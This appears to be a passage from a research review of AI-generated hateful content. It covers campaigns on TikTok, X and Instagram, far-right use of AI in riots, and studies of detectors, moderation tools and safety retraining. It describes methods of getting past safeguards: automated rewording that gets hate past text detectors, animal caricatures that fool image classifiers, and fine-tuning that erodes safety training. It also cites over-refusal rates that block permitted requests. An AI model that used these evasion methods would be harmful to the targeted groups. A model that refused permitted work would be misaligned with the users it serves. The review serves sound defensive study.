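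### Antisemitic posts on five large platforms

CyberWell, a non-profit that tracks antisemitism online, gives much more detail about the large platforms in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (May 2026). Its analysts used keyword searches, detection software and manual review to confirm 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, almost all from June 2025 onward. The posts had 30.3 million views in total. About a third showed Jews as greedy, and about a fifth concerned the Holocaust, more often mocking it than denying it.

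CyberWell also checked how many of the posts the platforms had removed. It published percentages, and the counts in the table follow from them.

| Platform | Posts found | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67.0% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

The overall removal rate is higher than the 52.5% that CyberWell reported for antisemitic posts of every kind in 2025. This doesn't mean that platforms handle AI content better, because X, which removes the least, supplied only 8% of the AI posts, compared with 37% of the posts in the 2025 figures. If X had supplied 37% of the AI posts and each platform's removal rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 50%.

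The AI posts were also more violent, which raises the removal rate. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews. These posts made up about a third of the collection, which implies a removal rate of roughly 52% for the rest. Many of the posts that stayed up used coded language, jokes or a "satire" label.

CyberWell reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, and it had flagged one song for removal across the platforms. The companies would probably have removed less without that help. A removal rate also doesn't measure how long a post was up, and CyberWell found that violent posts often gained hundreds of thousands of views or more before they were removed.

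A significant share of the 307 posts contain copies of that song, which celebrates attacks on Tel Aviv and came from a single creator. One Instagram user's fake news reports made up 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views. CyberWell also reports that AI-generated antisemitism called for or justified violence more than twice as often as users' own posts did. The many copies of that one song could explain a good part of the difference.

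### Posts about Muslims, migrants and Black people

The largest of these collections concerns Muslims in India. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) covers 1,326 AI-generated images and videos that attacked Muslims, posted between May 2023 and May 2025 by 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram. Researchers picked accounts that regularly posted hateful content and had large followings. The main themes were sexualised pictures of Muslim women, dehumanising imagery (including Muslims drawn as snakes), conspiracy theories, and violence made to look attractive or funny.

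The center reports a total engagement of 27.3 million, but 24.5 million of that is views, nearly all on X. Instagram has the most likes, comments and shares, with 1.8 million, followed by X with about 772,000. The main channel for this material could therefore be either X or Instagram, depending on whether views count.

Such posts were rare until June 2024, when their number began to rise quickly. They peaked in September 2024, when a false story spread that Muslims were sabotaging railways, and again in March 2025, when pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli were popular. The second peak suggests that people who post hate pick up new image tools and styles at about the same time as everyone else.

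Researchers reported 187 of the posts to the platforms, and only one had come down by the time of publication. That is far below CyberWell's 63.5%, but the gap does not prove that platforms protect Jews better than Muslims. The two collections differ in country, language, period and mix of platforms, and CyberWell has a formal reporting channel with three of the companies. A fair test would involve reporting comparable posts about both groups through the same channel in the same month.

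Evidence of hateful AI content about migrants and Black people comes mainly from journalists and campaigners, who collect striking examples rather than sampling systematically. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found AI videos that showed or celebrated violence against migrants in small boats. The videos had almost 8.5 million views in total, and nearly four million of those were for one video that mocked South Asian migrants. Eleven of the accounts that posted racist AI videos also sold goods such as energy drinks and phone accessories through TikTok, so some of their owners may have cared more about sales than about migration.

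TikTok removed 23 videos after the journalists contacted it. The company said it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it. That figure can only include violations that somebody has found, so there could still be many undetected ones.

In July 2025, *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, by the American media watchdog Media Matters, described TikTok videos that used old caricatures of Black people, and some that targeted Asians, Jews and immigrants. The most watched video, a joke about police shooting Black people, had 14.2 million views. *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, described more than 150 YouTube channels with AI videos that romanticised slavery.

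It is often hard to tell which tool made a video. Media Matters suspected Google's Veo 3 because some clips carried its label, some captions named it, and none of the clips ran longer than eight seconds, Veo's limit at the time. The label is good evidence, but the clip length is not, because many video generators made clips of five to ten seconds. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism saw what appeared to be a Veo watermark on five videos and could not identify the tool for most of the others. Researchers therefore can't use these collections to rank companies by how much hate their tools produce.

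### How much AI content is hateful

All of these researchers except Gaba and De Cristofaro set out to find hateful or far-right material, so their counts have no denominator. The number of hateful AI posts on a platform, $H$, depends on two things:

$$H = A \times h$$

Here $A$ is the total number of AI posts and $h$ is the share that are hateful. If ten times as many people start using image generators and $h$ stays the same, $H$ rises tenfold. The steep rise in India in 2024 could have happened this way, without AI users becoming more hateful on average.

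CyberWell found 110 hateful AI-generated posts on TikTok, but this is only a minimum, so it doesn't show how common such posts are. TikTok has said that it hosts 1.3 billion posts labelled as AI-generated. CyberWell's count would be consistent with one in ten million of them being hateful, which is 130 posts, or one in ten thousand, which is 130,000.

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, came closer to estimating the share of AI content that is hateful, because they started from AI content in general. For the research group AI Forensics, they scrolled through TikTok's recommended feed and found 383 accounts that posted AI content in bulk. Eight of these, or 2%, specialised in an antisemitic trend, and others posted racist or anti-immigrant videos. Almost a third of the 383 accounts posted sexualised images of women and girls.

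The 2% is a share of accounts, not of posts or views. It depends on TikTok's feed, which offers more of whatever a user watches to the end, so when the researchers watched videos from one trend, it showed them more from that trend. They also used an account based in Italy.

They then followed 354 of the accounts for a month, until mid-September 2025. These accounts had posted about 43,800 items and collected more than 4.5 billion views, about 103,000 per item. That total covers cartoon animals and talking toddlers as well as hate. One account that specialised in the antisemitic trend had almost 1.5 million views from 23 posts, about 65,000 each. Another that posted anti-immigrant videos had 8.4 million from 109, about 77,000 each. There is no sign in these figures that hateful posts drew more views than other content, though two accounts are too few to settle the question and a few very popular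 items raise the overall average.

Stanusch and colleagues also found that 55% of the AI posts had no label or disclosure, and that TikTok itself had labelled only about 1.4%. Missing labels affect the other collections too. CyberWell's analysts relied partly on labels, watermarks and captions to identify AI content, so they probably missed many posts whose makers didn't disclose using AI, especially the most realistic ones.

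### Hateful disinformation after attacks

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls in Southport, in northern England. False claims about his identity spread online, and rioters then attacked places that housed asylum seekers and harassed people they took for migrants. Less than three hours after the killings, an account on X posted an AI-generated picture of men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, with a crying child in front. Quinn and Milmo (2024) reported in *How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence* that the picture had 900,000 views within days. An anti-immigration Facebook group advertised a rally in Middlesbrough with an AI-generated picture of a large crowd.

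In *The Weaponisation of AI*, Buarque (2025) studied an anonymous X account with more than 530,000 followers. The account was among the first to spread false information about the attacker, according to LSE, the London university that funded the study. Buarque and an assistant collected all 388 of its posts from 4 July to 4 August 2024 and classified them independently. About 152 used pictures or video to promote the idea that migrants or Muslims are replacing, exterminating or taking over from white Europeans. Both coders counted 39 of these posts as using AI-generated images, so about three-quarters used none.

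The 39 AI posts averaged 1.14 million views. Buarque concludes that AI images can make a post much more likely to go viral, but the article gives no average for the account's other posts to compare against. Even if the AI posts did get more views, the reason may be that the account used AI images when public attention was highest. Comparing them with ordinary images that the account posted on the same day, about the same subject, would remove much of this problem.

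Dublin had an anti-immigrant riot on 23 November 2023. Dunne's *Too Far Right* describes how messages in the Dublin and British riots moved between mainstream platforms and smaller ones with little or no moderation. This makes it hard to trace how a particular image spread, because a researcher who watches only X will miss any earlier circulation on other platforms.

By 2026 far-right groups were using chatbots as well as image generators. *From posts to protests* (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined the unrest that followed two stabbing cases in Southampton and Belfast that June. AI-made posters advertised protests in Belfast that turned into riots. A far-right group also published screenshots in which it apparently gave Google's Gemini a very poor recording of the Belfast attack and asked what the attacker was shouting. Gemini gave a confident answer, which people shared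 to justify action against the city's Muslims.

If the screenshots are genuine, the request contained nothing hateful, and the answer need not have either. A safeguard that screens for hateful words would have found none. A model that reported it could not make out the words would have been more useful here than one trained to refuse slurs.

O'Connor and colleagues counted about 87,000 posts on X calling for the mass deportation of non-white people in the first half of June, compared with 58,000 in the whole of May. They did not count how many used AI, so the rise cannot be used to measure AI's contribution. VOX-Pol's *Trigger Events, Digital Amplification, and Anti-Immigration Mobilisation in the UK* describes a modest role for AI. It argues that the networks that turn a local crime into a national campaign already exist, and AI only has to make it faster to blame someone and harder to retract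 the accusation. The Southport figures fit this view, since most of the account's conspiracy material did not use AI.

### Extremist pictures remade by commercial models

In *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) used examples from Dublin and Southport to study what happens to far-right images when they pass through commercial AI systems. They collected extremist images from Telegram and X, converted each into a text prompt, and gave the prompts to commercial image models.

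The new pictures often lacked the most explicit markers of the originals, but the underlying bias frequently survived, moved to another part of the picture or took a new form. Suppose, for example, that an original shows a crowd of dark-skinned men under an extremist emblem, advancing on a frightened blonde woman. The remade picture might drop the emblem but keep the crowd, the woman and the menace. A filter that recognises emblems would block the first picture and pass the second. It would also pass the animal caricatures that Chu and colleagues studied.

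Crichton and Torres argue that generative AI suits far-right imagery because of biases and visual tendencies built into commercial models. Their results are consistent with this, but the bias could also enter through the prompt. A prompt that describes a threatening crowd of foreigners already contains the hostile idea, and an unbiased model that followed instructions well would still draw it.

Neutral prompts should give different results under the two explanations. If a model is biased, a plain request for a crowd at a port or a street in a mixed neighbourhood should also produce a more menacing picture when the people are dark-skinned, but not if the bias is in the prompt. The markers could also disappear at either stage, because the description may leave out an emblem before the image model can refuse to draw it. Reading the prompts alongside both sets of pictures would show which stage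 was responsible.

### Altered models on sharing sites

Some people share altered image models instead of pictures, and each model can produce any number of pictures. The best-studied site for sharing these models is Civitai, which had about three million registered users in late 2024. Many of the files on the site are low-rank adapters.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied "bounties" on Civitai, in which users offer others payment to make a model or image. They collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. By the site's own ratings of the example images, 43% were unsuitable for work, mostly because of nudity or sex, though that rating also covers graphic violence. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests, or 6.7%, were for images of real people, most often famous women.

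How much of the material was hateful is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the requests into eight themes, which did not include hate. A request for a racist caricature would have fallen under fictional characters, style or miscellaneous. They also ran the example images through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged sex, violence and self-harm. It did not return a category for hate, so the results do not show whether any of the images were hateful.

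Sexual and hateful material also overlap. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found misogynistic tropes in the models that people share on Civitai. Sexual content alone does not make an image hateful, but demeaning women as a group does, and classifying such an image as "adult" hides this. The Indian collection has the same overlap, since its sexualised pictures of Muslim women attack them for both their religion and their sex.

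According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the rules at Civitai and a similar hub, Hugging Face, focus on what visitors can see, such as the sample pictures on a model's page. But a page with harmless samples can offer a model built to make sexual images of a real person, a problem that moderators on social networks do not face. A model built to make racist caricatures could look just as innocent, so a researcher who wants to measure hate on these sites would have to run the models and score the images they produce.

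*Monet* (2026), a study of harmful image models across several hubs, notes that earlier research had mostly looked at particular kinds of harmful model on single sites. Much of it focused on sexual deepfakes. That focus is reasonable because these deepfakes harm identifiable people, but it leaves the demand for hateful models poorly measured.

### Views, belief and persuasion

View counts do not show whether someone agreed with a post, was disgusted by it or watched it twice. The totals also cannot be compared between platforms. On Facebook and Instagram, CyberWell could count views only for videos, because those platforms do not show views for still pictures. Most of the Indian total comes from X, where the researchers could count views for ordinary posts.

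Comments give a little more information about how viewers responded. Media Matters found approving replies under the anti-Black videos, including one with more than 2,000 likes. These people understood the message and liked it, but they may well have already held the same views. Stanusch and colleagues checked up to 50 comments on each AI post. Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one that mentioned AI or questioned whether the content was real, and the rate was higher for political content and fake news reports. A lack of such comments is hard to interpret, because viewers have no reason to ask whether something like a cartoon monkey is real.

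Some fakes are known to have fooled people. In late 2025, AI videos appeared to show Black women misusing food benefits, and Fox News reported them as real before issuing a correction, according to the OECD's *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025). The videos fitted a stereotype familiar to many Americans, which may be why nobody checked them.

None of the collections described here included an experiment on persuasion, so they cannot show whether the posts turned anyone against a group or mainly reached people who were already hostile. In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read AI-written propaganda, human-written propaganda or an unrelated text, and then compare their opinions. To study hatred, they also have to measure how people feel about the group as well as whether they accept the claim, because someone may disbelieve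 a story about an invented crime and still become more afraid of immigrants. A test of propaganda about sanctions or foreign wars would not detect that change.

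## Studies of detectors, filters and corrective training

People cannot look at every post, so social networks use detectors to find hateful content. Developers of generative models use them to check users' requests and the models' output. Researchers test detectors on material that people have already labelled. They also study corrective training, which changes the model itself so that it produces less hateful material.

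### Precision, recall and the F1 score

A detector can miss a hateful item or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Misses lower its recall, and false alarms lower its precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

- $TP$ is the number of hateful items that the detector flags.
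- $FN$ is the number of hateful items that it misses.
- $FP$ is the number of harmless items that it flags.

The F1 score is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector needs to do well on both to get a high score.

Chu and colleagues ran five detectors on 4,370 hateful pictures from their AnimalFarm study, all of which showed cartoon characters in place of people. The best detector was GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they asked to judge each picture. It flagged 73.9% of the pictures and missed about 1,140.

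This test measures only recall. Every picture was hateful, so no flag could be wrong, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 3,495 hateful pictures and 3,650 harmless ones. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 0.761 and an F1 score of 0.864, which implies a precision of almost 1:

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.761}{1 + 0.761} \approx 0.864$$

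GPT-5.5 hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly a quarter of the hateful pictures.

### Cartoon animals and human faces

Thirty of the AnimalFarm scenes came from existing pictures of people, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives each detector's recall on those originals, on the versions in which image systems replaced the people with cartoon characters, and on all 4,370 pictures.

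| Detector | Originals with people | Edited versions | All 4,370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard v1.2 7B | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

OpenAI's and Amazon's moderation services flagged none of the 30 originals, so the researchers left them out of the main test.

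About 450 of the pictures, or 10.4%, got past all five detectors. A social network that blocked anything flagged by any of the five would therefore have a recall of only 89.6%, and it would also block everything that any of them flagged by mistake. Some of the missed pictures may contain an insult that only someone who knows the original scene would notice, as the raters did.

Chu and colleagues suspect that detectors rely too much on human faces. They examined pairs of pictures in which Q16 had flagged the human version but not the animal one. In one pair, the hate score was 0.734 for the human version and 0.342 for the animal version, and the face contributed much less to the animal version's score. With LlavaGuard, they covered one patch of a picture at a time and recorded how the score changed. Covering a caricatured human face lowered the score, but covering the matching cat's face had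 little effect or raised it.

The researchers chose these pairs because they showed the failure, so they are not evidence of how often faces cause it. The results by character only partly fit the explanation. Labubu, the most human-looking character, was the easiest for four of the five detectors, and cats were the hardest for three. But Q16 did better on pigs (66.0%) than on Labubu (62.4%), perhaps because a pig is itself a familiar insult.

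A change of style could also explain part of the drop, because the originals came from Wikimedia Commons and the animal versions came from image generators. Researchers could separate the two causes by having the same generators redraw the scenes with the people left in.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

The simplest remedy is to give detectors better instructions. Chu and colleagues gave four detectors a fuller description of hateful imagery and told them to imagine the characters as people. LlavaGuard's recall rose from 28.8% to 64.4%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 76.1% to 79.3%.

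A three-step method worked much better. Gemini 3.1 Flash described each picture, rewrote the description with people in place of the characters, and judged the new description. This method caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures with only three false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.962. Without the rewriting step, it caught 69.2%, and the published scores imply about 170 false alarms.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to go through the same steps on its own. They trained it first on 1,338 labelled pictures and then with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct verdicts. The fine-tuned model had a recall of 97.2% and an F1 score of 0.979. It caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures, although they had kept Labubu out of its training.

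The fine-tuned detector has the higher F1 score, but a social network might be better off with the description method. The detector's scores imply about 50 false alarms, or 1.3% of the harmless pictures, compared with 0.08% for the description method. About half of the test pictures were hateful, and on a social network the share is surely far smaller. Precision depends on that share:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

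Here $p$ is the share of pictures that are hateful, $r$ is recall, and $f$ is the share of harmless pictures that the detector flags. If one picture in 1,000 is hateful, about 53% of the description method's flags would be correct, but only about 7% of the fine-tuned detector's. The 53% figure is imprecise because it is based on only three false alarms, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance.

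It is uncertain whether either remedy would work for other kinds of picture. Chu and colleagues trained and tested on different scenes, but all of them came from the same set of 65, and most drew on stereotypes from English-language websites. The harmless pictures showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes, which are easier to recognise as harmless than a Nazi cartoon reproduced in a history book. The description method also failed when its first step left out a small prop or some background writing, so it would probably struggle with a coded number on a shirt. Leng and colleagues' similar method for picture stories caught about four in five harmful ones, which suggests that the idea works for other kinds of picture, though somewhat less well.

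### Commercial moderation tools

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 1,500 pictures their raters had labelled. The table compares the results for violence and hate speech.

| Tool | Violence: precision | Violence: recall | Hate: precision | Hate: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 93.4% | 68.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 93.7% | 63.4% | 100% | 6.8% |
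| ShieldGemma | 59.3% | 37.2% | 22.4% | 56.0% |

The researchers conclude that moderation systems have high precision and low recall. This fairly describes how the two commercial services handle violence, but for hate it fits only Rekognition. The raters found hate in about 240 of the pictures. Rekognition flagged about 17 of these and no others, so its measured precision was perfect, but with so few flags its true precision could be as low as about 84%.

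OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma had no specific category for hate speech in pictures, so the researchers counted any flag as a detection of hate. This probably explains OpenAI's odd result, since a tool that flags gore and nudity will mostly flag pictures that are not hateful. ShieldGemma's precision of 22.4% is only slightly better than chance, because about 16% of all the pictures were hateful and flagging at random would give the same percentage.

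Low recall can also distort comparisons between image models. In a larger set of pictures made from hate-speech requests, Rekognition flagged 18.7% of FLUX.1-dev's output and 1.5% of AbsoluteReality's, a twelvefold difference. In the sample that people rated, the rates were 62% and 32%, only a twofold difference.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. Q16 had the best F1 score for hate, 0.533, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that could read images, missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Both had lower F1 scores for hate on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, which may partly reflect a different share of hateful pictures in the two groups.

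In a small experiment on violent and sexual pictures, Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to turn photographs into oil paintings. Three classifiers trained on real pictures made more mistakes as the painted style grew stronger. Such classifiers could well miss a hateful cartoon or painting for the same reason.

### Detectors and text from newer models

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight text detectors on 7,838 texts from six language models. People had labelled 3,641 of the texts hateful. The best detector, TweetHate, had an F1 score of 0.864, and Perspective API had 0.821. Each score is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

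Most detectors did much worse on texts from GPT-4 than on those from GPT-3.5. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 to 0.621 and the OpenAI moderation tool's score fell from 0.905 to 0.658, but TweetHate's score barely changed.

Perspective's problem with newer models was false alarms rather than missed hate. It correctly passed only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. Together with the F1 scores, these pass rates imply that it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts and about 94% of GPT-3.5's. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. This may be partly due to the study's disguised requests, which tend to produce foul language even in harmless replies.

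In 2026 Becker and colleagues ran most of the same detectors on the original texts and got similar overall scores. Most detectors again did far worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. The researchers could not check whether detectors miss hateful text from newer OpenAI models, because GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced none.

Deliberate evasion is a more serious weakness. Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts that three detectors had caught and used programs to reword them until they passed. The most successful program got past each detector about 97% of the time, though some of the reworded texts were no longer hateful or no longer named the same group. Becker and colleagues found that this test slightly overstated the danger, because OpenAI's tool would have passed six of the 120 texts unchanged. OpenAI's newer moderation model was somewhat harder to evade, but even the least effective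 program got past it 71% of the time.

### Replacing offensive words inside pictures

Image models can also write slurs on signs, shirts and posters. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) first tried an ordinary filter, which extracts the text from a picture and passes it to a text detector. It caught 91% of the offensive words in FLUX's pictures but only 50% in Stable Diffusion XL's, where it missed misspelled words that people could still read.

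The researchers then built ToxicBench, a benchmark and training set with 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless one. They used it to retrain image models in three steps:

1. They have the model draw a scene that contains an offensive word, such as a panda with a sign.
2. They make a nearly identical picture in which the harmless word replaces the offensive one.
3. They add noise to the offensive picture, give the model the offensive request, and train it to produce the harmless picture.

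Training minimises the distance between what the model draws and the harmless picture:

$$L = \left\lVert\, w(t)\left(f_\theta\big(I_{\text{off}}(t),\, t,\, \phi(x)\big) - I_{\text{safe}}\right) \right\rVert$$

- $I_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the offensive picture with the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$.
- $\phi(x)$ is the offensive request after the text encoder has turned it into numbers.
- $f_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the clean picture.
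- $I_{\text{safe}}$ is the harmless picture.
- $w(t)$ gives more weight to the steps at which the writing becomes clear.

The training uses low-rank adapters to change only the few layers that render text in images. When the researchers applied it to more layers, it was much less effective at suppressing offensive words.

In a user study, people judged whether pictures were unsafe or, for harmless words, whether they could read the writing.

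| Requested word | What people reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Unsafe | 78.7% | 26.6% |
| Offensive and misspelled | Unsafe | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmless | Readable | 83.4% | 55.4% |

The method therefore works on misspelled words that were not in the training data, but it also makes a third of the previously readable harmless words unreadable. It roughly preserves the quality of the scenery but not of the writing, although *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the research centre where Kumar works, reports that image quality does not suffer. An automatic score for how well a picture with a harmless word matches its request fell from 91.4 to 85.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 82.2 to 71.4 for Stable Diffusion XL.

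The word list contains sexual terms and general insults as well as slurs, so the results do not measure hate alone. The method would also do little about a hateful slogan made of ordinary words.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure trains an image model to lose a whole idea, such as nudity. A well-known method called ESD reverses the guidance that normally pulls a picture towards its prompt. It trains the network so that, when a prompt contains the unwanted concept $\mathbf{c}$, the network predicts

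$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathbf{c}} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\varnothing})$$

Both predictions in this formula come from an unchanged copy of the original model, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the original predicts 0.5 for a pixel without the concept and 0.7 with it. At $\eta = 1$, the retrained network learns to predict 0.3 when given the concept. The concept now lowers the prediction by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2, which moves the picture away from the concept.

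Kumar and colleagues measured the side effects of using ESD against offensive words in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted how many letters separated the requested word from the closest match in the picture. The average rose from 3.6 to 6.9 for offensive words, but also from 3.2 to 5.3 for harmless ones. The score for how well pictures matched their requests fell from 26.4 to 21.6. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly render words even before this change, so these figures are a poor guide to newer models.

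They also tried AURA, a method that weakens the parts of a network most active on toxic text. It raised the count by 2.6 letters for offensive words and 2.2 for harmless ones, so it mostly made the model worse at writing in general.

Erasing a hateful symbol from a model would cause other problems. If the swastika were erased, the model could not draw it for a lesson on Nazi Germany, and it might also draw the Hindu and Buddhist symbol badly. Erasure would help even less against hateful scenes made of ordinary people and objects.

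The effects of safety training may not last. Alam, Saadi and colleagues took image models that had been trained to suppress certain concepts, fine-tuned them on harmless material, and found that the protection often failed. People routinely fine-tune open-weight models to add a style or a character, so they could undo a safeguard by accident.

### Developers' figures and outside audits

Developers often report much better results than outside auditors do. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 97.1% of outcomes from GPT-4o's image generation complied with its policy, even though testers were trying to get round the safeguards. In AnimalFarm, 66.6% of requests to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for new scenes produced a hateful picture.

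Both figures can be right because the two tests used different versions and were scored differently. OpenAI's test covered a chat model that could refuse requests, while Chu and colleagues sent theirs to GPT Image 2 through its programming interface. OpenAI scored outcomes against its own policy, and the AnimalFarm raters applied a definition of hate that Anthropic publishes for content moderation.

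The mix of requests may matter most, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate for one type of request. If 3% of the requests in a company's test were for hateful scenes with cartoon animals and the model fulfilled two-thirds of them, they would add only two percentage points to the overall failure rate.

For text, a developer's figures can depend on its own detector. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI measured GPT-4's toxicity before release with its own moderation tool, which scored only 0.658 on GPT-4's texts in their test. If false alarms were again the main cause of that low score, OpenAI's measurement would have overstated GPT-4's toxicity. OpenAI's newer moderation model did best on the texts that Becker and colleagues generated, but they had labelled those texts with another OpenAI model, and this may have raised its score.

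Outside audits are not always independent of the developer. OpenAI had already seen some of the requests that the Anti-Defamation League used to test Sora 2. A fair comparison between a developer's tests and an outside audit would need new requests, and both would have to use the same version of the system and the same raters.

### What stricter filters cost

According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, letting the chat model refuse image requests raised the share of outcomes that complied with policy by 1.6 percentage points and the rate of wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. At those rates, if 1% of a million requests broke the rules, the extra refusals would prevent about 160 violations and block about 84,000 permitted requests. Permitted requests in such tests are probably more borderline than everyday ones, so fewer would be blocked in practice.

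Rates of wrongful blocking vary enormously, partly because the harmless material differs so much in difficulty.

| Filter | Harmless material | Wrongly blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | GPT-4's harmless texts in HateBench | 53.7% |
| GPT-4V | Harmless pictures in UnsafeBench's hate category | 42.5% |
| Q16 | The same pictures | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o's image safeguards | Permitted requests | 14.4% |
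| Chu and colleagues' description method | Everyday cartoon pictures | 0.08% |

People who counter hate are especially likely to set off a filter, because they have to name the group under attack and often quote the insult. Shen and colleagues found that "gay" was the most influential word for each of three text detectors. In one of Becker and colleagues' tests, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including expressions of pride. They traced the errors to the score at which they had set Perspective to flag a text. A moderator who uses the same cut-off score for all groups could silence some of the people the filter should protect.

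Chatbots have a similar fault, and some refuse nearly a third of requests to remove the hate from a post. Filters may block the work of historians, teachers and satirists even more often, because historians and teachers need to show hateful symbols and slogans, and satirists imitate the people they mock. None of these tests used museum pictures, lesson materials or satire, so they don't measure how often such work is blocked.

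Giving a filter more context can reduce how often it blocks harmless requests. Leng and colleagues' checker, which read every request in a conversation, blocked very few harmless picture stories. A stated purpose, such as historical research, is also context, but users can invent one, so a filter that always accepted it would be easy to bypass.
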